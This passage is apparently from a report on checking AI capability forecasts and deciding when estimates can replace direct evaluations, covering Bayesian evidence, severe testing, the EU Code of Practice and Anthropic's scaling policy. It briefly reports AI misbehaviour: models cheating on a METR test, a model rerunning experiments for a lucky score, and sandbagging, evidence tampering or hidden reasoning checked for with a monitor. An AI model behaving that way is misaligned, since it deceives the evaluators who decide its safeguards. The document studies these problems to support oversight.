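A perfect hit is therefore modest evidence. On the scale in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022), ratios from 3 to 10 are "moderate" evidence and those from 1 to 3 are "anecdotal". Someone who gave the narrow forecast a 20% chance of being better should raise that to 46% after a perfect hit. A result of 30 hours counts as a hit for both forecasts, but it slightly favours the wide one.

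A miss can be much more informative than a hit. A result at the median favours the narrow forecast by at most the ratio of the two widths, but a result in the tail can favour the wide forecast by far more, because the narrow forecast's density there falls towards zero. If the narrow forecast is right, the average check favours it by 2.2 to 1 (using the geometric mean), and five independent checks would favour it by nearly 50 to 1. If the wide forecast is right, a single average check favours the wide forecast by about 60 to 1.

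The most extreme ratios arise only because the narrow forecast leaves no room for surprises. If its author had allowed a 5% chance that the result would follow the wide curve instead, no result could count against the forecast by more than 20 to 1.

### Near the data and far from it

The value of a check also depends on how far the check is from the data behind the method. For example, two trend lines with doubling times of four and five months might cross in the middle of a year of data, and a new measurement, with a random error of 0.4 doublings, might fall exactly on the four-month line.

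| When the measured model came out | Gap between the two lines | Support for the four-month line |
|---|---|---|
| Within the data, two months after the lines cross | 7% | 1.03 to 1 |
| Three months after the last model in the data | 37% | 1.9 to 1 |
| Two years after the last model in the data | a factor of 2.8 | 1,100 to 1 |

A correct prediction within the range of the existing data barely helps distinguish between possible growth rates. A correct prediction one step beyond the data supports using the method for the next release, but it is still weak evidence about the growth rate. The growth rate largely determines a prediction two years out, so a correct one is strong evidence for that rate. But a correct prediction about software tasks doesn't establish the growth rate for hacking or for work inside a company.

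*Model Evaluation* (2020), a paper in the philosophy of science, distinguishes a model's success in one use from its reliability in a type of use. The most direct way to establish reliability is to check a sample of those uses, but this is sometimes impossible or undesirable. For example, scientists don't want to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to find out whether their simulation of the fallout works. They can test the simulation on other materials in other places, but if the terrain there is simpler, good results may be only weak evidence that it is reliable near the reactor. An evaluator who checks a method on harmless tasks and then uses it for dangerous ones faces the same difficulty.

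### Confirmation and verification

The best-known argument against inferring too much from a successful prediction comes from the earth sciences. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) defines verification as a demonstration of truth and argues that it is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof. Models of groundwater or the climate are open, because scientists know their inputs only partly and must add assumptions to make them work.

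It is a logical fallacy to call a model verified because its prediction came true. A person who stays at home whenever it rains may also stay at home in sunshine, so finding them there doesn't prove that it is raining. Different models can also produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel out. In a capability forecast, a growth rate that is too high can offset a starting horizon that is too low, so that the prediction is right for one date but too high for later ones.

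Oreskes and colleagues conclude that a match with observations can at most partly confirm a model. They cite a review of five studies that compared earlier models' predictions with what happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, and in several cases the modellers had relied on records too short to cover the range of natural conditions. Forecasters who fit a growth rate to AI models from only a year or two run a similar risk.

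More matches, and more varied ones, give stronger confirmation. In *Confirmation and Climate Models* (Lloyd and Parker, 2009), Lloyd similarly argues that a climate model gains additional support when it fits several variables. A capability forecaster could predict a model's 50% horizon, its 80% horizon and its success rate on a new set of tasks. If all three predictions are correct, it is less likely that they are correct only because errors cancelled out, though the three results are not fully independent.

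*Model Evaluation* proposes testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, instead of trying to confirm the model as a whole. Scientists usually know from the start that some of a model's assumptions are false, so they have little reason to test whether all of it is true. People who consider a model confirmed may also trust outputs that nobody has checked. A forecaster can claim that a straight line will predict the next AI model's horizon to within a factor of 2 without believing that AI progress follows a straight line, and a successful check can support that narrower claim. This answers much of the worry about false assumptions, but cancelling errors remain a problem whenever the purpose is to forecast further ahead than the check.

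### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006), a claim passes a severe test when the result agrees with it and would very probably have agreed less well if the claim were false. For example, a high mark in a hard exam is good evidence that a student has mastered the material, because a student who hadn't would very rarely do so well.

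By this standard, the narrow forecast of Model X would not pass a severe test if the result fell between 13 and 30 hours. The result would fall in that range about 43% of the time even if the wide forecast were right.

An upper bound that held can be even weaker evidence. METR's bound for April 2026 held for GPT-5.4, but a bound ten times as high would have held too, so the result can't show that the bound was tight. It also doesn't show that the method is safe, because a single bound would usually hold even if the method's 97.5% bounds held only 80% of the time. One success favours the claimed rate over the lower one by only 0.975/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1.

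Mayo and Spanos describe a similar mistake by an invented character, Ms Rosy, who tests whether a quantity exceeds 12 using a measurement with a standard error of 0.2. The result is 12.3, too close to 12 to be statistically significant, and she infers that the true value is at most 12.1. But if the true value were 12.1, a result above 12.3 would occur only 16% of the time, so the test would probably not have revealed a value slightly above 12.1. The same result is excellent evidence that the value is at most 13.

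This reasoning can also show how well a measurement supports a bound. Measurements of 12 and 18 hours both fall below a 20-hour bound, but they don't support it equally well. If METR's measurements of Model X had a 95% range of a factor of 2 each way and the true horizon were 20 hours, a result above 12 hours would occur 93% of the time. A measurement of 12 would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true horizon is no higher than 20. A result above 18 hours would occur only 62% of the time, so a measurement of 18 would be weaker evidence. The psychologist Brian Haig praises this feature of Mayo's approach in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019). He objects that ordinary confidence intervals treat every value inside them as equally well tested.

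Van Dongen and colleagues reply that Mayo's measure leaves out the rival explanations. In one of her examples, discharge from a damaged cooling system threatens an ecosystem if it reaches 153 degrees Fahrenheit. The average reading is 152, with a standard error of 1. Mayo's formula gives a severity of only 0.16 to the claim that the true temperature exceeds 153, whether the normal temperature is 150 degrees or 100. Van Dongen and colleagues find this absurd, because a reading of 152 would be clear cause for alarm if the normal temperature were 100.

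Their example seems to confuse the strength of the evidence with the urgency of acting. A reading of 152 is poor evidence for a temperature above 153 in either case, though it may be a good reason to act. Their general point is sound, because an evaluator can't say how probable a hit would be if the forecast were false without saying what would be true instead. For Model X, the 43% came from using the wide forecast as the rival, and a different rival would have given a different figure.

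### When one miss is enough

A single miss refutes a method that allows no exceptions, such as one that puts a hard upper limit on any agent's score. Most methods do allow exceptions. A sound 95% interval misses about once in 20 checks, so a result just outside it is no reason to abandon the method. A large miss is stronger evidence against it. If the narrow forecast for Model X were sound, a result at least as extreme as 60 hours would occur about once in ten million checks.

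Even a small miss is serious for an upper bound. If 97.5% bounds really hold only 80% of the time, a miss is eight times as likely as claimed. Each success favours the claimed rate by only 1.2 to 1, so it takes about ten successes to offset one miss. A developer who relies on the bound to decide on safeguards should stop using it after a miss until someone explains what went wrong.

A prediction can fail for reasons unrelated to the method. Oreskes and colleagues point out that a failed prediction shows something is wrong, but often not whether the fault lies in the main hypothesis or in an added assumption. In capability estimates, the usually suspected causes are the checkpoint, the scoring rule and the measurement. For example, the prediction for Claude Mythos Preview was too high, but METR had tested an early version of the model.

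Such an explanation has to account for the size of the miss. METR's correction to its curve fit in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, so an error of that kind can't explain a forecast that was wrong by a factor of 3. The evaluator also has to be willing to discard a successful prediction for the same reason. For example, an evaluator who dismisses a miss because it involved the wrong checkpoint would have to dismiss a hit on that checkpoint too.

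An unchecked explanation for a miss should only partly preserve confidence in the method. Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident in a method and thinks there is a 10% chance that the tested checkpoint is the wrong one. The evaluator then sees a large miss, which was practically impossible if the method was sound and the checkpoint was right, and 30% likely if either was wrong. Confidence in the method should fall to 47%. If the checkpoint turns out to be wrong, confidence should return to 90%, because the check was uninformative. If the checkpoint was right, confidence should fall to nearly zero.

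Someone who keeps blaming a method's failures on its inputs may be using a method that doesn't suit the available data. *Model Evaluation* requires a model to suit its user and the circumstances of use as well as its subject. If evaluators can usually get only early checkpoints and disputed scores, a method that needs better data is inadequate for them, even if its formula is correct.

### Designing an informative check

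A check is more informative if the forecaster records the prediction in advance, along with the model, the tasks and the scoring rule. Without a record, readers can't tell how many other predictions the forecaster made. If a forecaster tries ten worthless methods, each with an independent 10% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one will succeed about 65% of the time, and the forecaster can present it as the only one tried.

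However, recording a prediction doesn't make it demanding. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, argues that an advance record may help others judge a test's severity in Mayo's sense, but not in the philosopher Karl Popper's. Popper wanted tests of predictions that had a probability well below one half given existing knowledge and that contradicted an accepted rival theory. People can judge both conditions from the prediction itself. Rubin adds that a record loses its value even in Mayo's sense if researchers are allowed to depart from the plan after seeing the data. A forecaster should therefore also record which problems with the checkpoint or the measurement would void the check.

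A correct prediction is stronger evidence if it was narrow. In a hypothetical medical trial, van Dongen and colleagues compared a specific hypothesis about the success rates of two treatments with a vague one. When the results matched both, the specific hypothesis gained more support from 8 patients than the vague one did from 40. It also lost support quickly when the results differed from its prediction, so a forecaster shouldn't make a range narrower than the evidence allows to make a correct prediction more impressive.

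The check should be far enough from the data for the competing methods to disagree, but still within what the test can measure. Choosing the right tasks can matter as much as waiting for a later model. For example, one method might give Model X a 20-hour horizon with a slope β of 1, while another gives it a 10-hour horizon with a slope of about 1.6. On five-hour tasks, they predict success rates of 80% and 75%. If the model passes 24 of 30 such tasks, exactly as the first method predicts, the result favours that method by only 1.2 to 1. On 20-hour tasks, the predictions are 50% and 25%, and 15 passes out of 30 would favour the first method by 75 to 1. Timing two people on each task would take 1,200 hours for the 20-hour set and 300 for the five-hour set, but the five-hour set would provide little evidence about which method is right.

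## Deciding whether an estimate can replace a direct test

An estimate can replace a direct test only if an error of typical size would not change the decision. To check this, the evaluator widens the estimate into a range, using the error found in back-tests that predicted equally far beyond their data, and accepts the estimate only if the unfavourable end of that range is still on the safe side of the threshold.

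Suppose a developer has to add safeguards before it releases any model with a 50% horizon above 40 hours, and an estimate puts Model X at 12 hours. If the method tends to be off by a factor of 2, the unfavourable end of the range is 24 hours, which is below the threshold, so the estimate can replace a direct test. If it tends to be off by a factor of 4, the unfavourable end is 48 hours, and the developer should test the model directly. When the claim is that a model can do something, such as a job, the low end of the range is the unfavourable one.

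An estimate becomes less reliable the further ahead it extrapolates, because errors in a growth rate compound. A method that was off by a factor of 1.5 at three months could be off by a factor of about 5 at twelve months, since 1.5⁴ is about 5.

One cautious choice for the error is the method's largest underestimate so far. If the next case resembles the n cases in the back-test, its error will exceed that maximum with probability 1/(n + 1). In the back-test on six METR measurements, the straight line's largest underestimate was a factor of about 1.5, which would raise an estimate of 12 hours only to 18. But that back-test produced only three cases, so the next error would be larger one time in four. Reducing that chance to 5% would require 19 cases.

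### What each mistake costs

The rule ignores how bad a mistake would be. If p is the chance that the model is above the threshold, L is the loss from wrongly passing it, and C is the cost of the test, the developer should test when:

p × L > C

If a test costs $500,000, including the delay, and a wrong pass costs $50 million, the test is worth running when p is above 1%. The table assumes log-normal errors and treats the error factor as a 95% range.

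| Error factor | Unfavourable end | Chance that Model X is above 40 hours | Simple rule | Cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 h | 0.03% | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | 36 h | 1.6% | Accept | Test |
| 4 | 48 h | 4.4% | Test | Test |

With a 95% range, the simple rule allows up to a 2.5% chance of a wrong pass. That is reasonable if a wrong pass is about 40 times as bad as running a test, but too lenient if it is worse than that. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the chance has to be below 0.1%, and showing this from back-tests alone would take 999 outcomes. No method of estimating AI capabilities has a record anywhere near that long. For the worst harms, an estimate can therefore replace a test only when the model is very far below the threshold.

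An unnecessary test also takes evaluators away from models that need their attention more. A test is less useful if it might miss the capability. If it would detect only half the models above the threshold, it would prevent only half the loss, and the break-even chance in the example would double to 2%. METR's January suite, with its limit of 16 hours, couldn't have determined whether a model met a 40-hour threshold.

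### The evidence behind the number

To apply the rule, readers need the 12-hour figure along with the model version and test conditions, the method's past errors, and how hard the testers tried to elicit the reference models' abilities. They also need a date or event after which the estimate no longer holds.

Some of the relevant facts are known only to the developer. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions and received answers to the most critical ones five days later. The table summarises the main assurances and why each matters.

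| Subject | What OpenAI affirmed | What could follow if it were untrue |
|---|---|---|
| Training | It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The scores could be too low, and the model's written reasoning might not reveal it |
| Elicitation | It had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically | The projection could start too low |
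| Expected trends | The measured capabilities matched trends based on the growth in effective training compute | The model could be a break from the trend |
| Contrary evidence | It knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's core results | METR could have missed a known strength |
| Internal use | It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | The model could have had a chance to tamper with the evidence |

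METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them, and its conclusion depends on them. If OpenAI had withheld a tool that doubled the model's horizon, METR's upper projection would also have doubled, to well above the 20 hours in its argument about risk.

METR could check some of the assurances indirectly. It tried two other scaffolds, and both seemed to work less well than its own. It also reviewed 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance. The automated monitor used in this review had earlier caught 79% of artificial examples. But these checks couldn't rule out a training method that OpenAI had not mentioned.

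Information about the model can also change during a test. OpenAI told METR on 11 November 2025 which checkpoint was final, then warned a day later that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. An assurance should therefore name the checkpoint and require the developer to report later problems.

OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight. Unverified assurances are still better than none, because the developer would have to answer for a specific written statement that later turned out to be false.

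### What the European code allows

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to meet their duties under the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods before putting it on the market, and normally to have independent evaluators do so too.

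They can do less if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer also needs to know it well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
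- It scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities related to the risk. Negligible errors, and small gains that add no material risk, don't count.
- No known difference between the models would materially increase the risk.

The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together, shows that Opus is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

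A developer that meets the conditions can skip the independent evaluators and some of the reporting. It still has to run the benchmarks and allow a margin for measurement error. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The exemption mostly allows estimates in the safer direction, from a more capable model to a less capable one. A developer can't use it for a model that clearly exceeds everything already assessed, where extrapolation is least reliable. The main danger is that a model has a specialised skill that the quick benchmarks miss.

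Under the Code, developers use forecasts for planning and run quick tests during development, but neither replaces the full assessment before release. Developers have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and can give a range or a probability distribution. They run the quick tests at trigger points, which they can define by time or training compute, for example.

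The Code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must reflect uncertainties such as weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This is close to the rule of widening an estimate by its back-test error, but the Code gives no formula for the margin.

### From compute triggers to overall judgement

Anthropic published the first company framework for managing catastrophic AI risks in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Earlier versions of the framework used growth in effective compute to decide when a new model needed a full assessment. Effective compute combines training compute with gains in algorithmic efficiency, so tripling both gives a ninefold increase. This trigger assumes that a small increase in effective compute can't produce a large gain in ability, but that assumption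 can fail when a new post-training method or scaffold adds a lot of ability with little extra compute.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stronger safeguards. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong overall argument for safety, and notes that one analysis could cover a broad category of models.

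The policy's threshold for automated AI research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. A forecast of such a doubling can therefore be enough to cross the threshold.

### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos Preview

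In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but it held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model" (*System Card*, 2026).

Mythos Preview did so well on Anthropic's automated research tasks that Anthropic could no longer use them to tell whether a model fell short of the threshold. The highest estimate of the acceleration in Anthropic's capability index was far above a doubling, so under the decision rule the index could not establish that the model was below the threshold, and Anthropic needed more direct evidence.

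Anthropic gave the most weight to its staff's daily use of the model. The model did not seem close to replacing them. In one failure Anthropic describes, the model finished an optimisation job and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of the same code, to try to get a lucky measurement. In another, it gave two confident, contradictory answers to a question that one quick test could have settled.

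Daily use involves real research work, including the ambiguous parts that formal tests leave out. But it has no fixed tasks or scoring rule, and one Anthropic officer made the final judgement. Anthropic concedes that outsiders will find it hard to see the basis for that judgement. According to its log of policy changes, Anthropic partly addressed this later that month by allowing the trust that helps oversee the company to request external review of its risk reports.

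The survey evidence was weaker. One of 18 staff members thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers, but held none.

Staff also reported being about four times as productive with the model as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this would less than double the pace of progress, because research also needs compute, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. If progress rises as a power of productivity, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.19 and a speed-up of about 1.3 times. With an exponent of 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double the pace and cross the threshold. The argument therefore depends more on the exponent, which is hard to measure,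 than on the exact survey result.

A low-confidence pass should expire soon. By November, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was close to a doubling. Later models contributed to that acceleration, so the estimate doesn't show that the April judgement was wrong, but relying on that judgement seven months later would have been unsafe.

### For and against relying on estimates

Estimates save time. The EU's Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, while an evaluator can calculate an index from published scores in an afternoon. Some tests are too slow to repeat on every version. Anthropic ran its expert reviews and its biology trials with human participants on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, then used automated scores to argue that the released version had comparable abilities. Developers might use quick estimates to avoid tests they could run. The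 cost rule addresses this in principle, but only if someone other than the developer sets L, since much of the loss from a wrong pass would fall on other people.

Estimates also give developers advance warning. METR points out that automated AI research and models that acquire their own resources can be dangerous even before a model is released. A developer may need months to improve its security, so it has to start before the model exists. This is a strong reason to make estimates early, but it doesn't justify skipping the test once the model is available.

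The main argument against estimates is that their errors are largest for unusual models, which are often the ones that matter most. If so, a back-test on ordinary models will understate the error for unusual ones. Easy-to-run tests can often identify a model as unusual when its abilities have improved broadly, as the capability index did for Mythos Preview. But a model with one exceptional skill can look ordinary on every test that doesn't measure that skill.

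Direct tests can also fail on unusual models. For example, METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no settled figure because the model cheated. So evaluators should compare an estimate with the test they could run, which may be far from ideal.

If evaluators directly test only the models that fail the rule, they never find out which models passed wrongly. They can correct for this by also testing a random sample of the models that pass, but the sample has to be fairly large. If 5% of passes are wrong and evaluators test one in ten, they have only about an 18% chance of finding an error among 40 passes.

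### When to test directly

A developer that relies on an estimate should switch to direct testing when any of these things happens:

- The unfavourable end of the estimate crosses the threshold, including through the passage of time. If horizons double every four months, an upper end of 24 hours for a developer's best model reaches 40 in about three months.
- The developer changes its architecture or training method, or greatly increases compute.
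- The model gets further post-training, new tools or a much larger token budget.
- A cheap test gives a result outside the range that the method predicted.
- The score of an important reference model changes, or evaluators find that they had elicited it poorly.
- An assurance from the developer turns out to be false or no longer applies.
- The model or a similar one causes a serious incident or comes close to doing so.
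- Evaluators find a much better way to elicit the capability.

Under the EU's Code, several of these events also require developers to update their risk reports. The Code separately says that developers must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Before a full test, an evaluator can try the model on a few tasks near the threshold. METR did this with two software projects that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, including an early checkpoint, failed all five attempts at each. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 20-hour horizon would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing all ten. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and at that rate such a model would have about a one-in-nine chance of failing every attempt at both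 projects. One attempt at each of ten tasks would have been more informative than five attempts at each of two.

A larger set of tasks could settle whether Model X needs the full test. Its estimated horizon is 12 hours, and an error factor of 4 puts the upper end at 48. Suppose the evaluator builds 12 tasks of about 40 hours each and runs the model once on each. With a slope β of 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon should pass about three. If Model X passes three, combining that result with the estimate lowers the upper end to about 31 hours, below the 40-hour threshold. If it passes six, the upper end stays well above 40 hours and the full test is necessary. Timing two people on each of the 12 tasks would take 960 hours, compared with 4,000 for a full set of 50.
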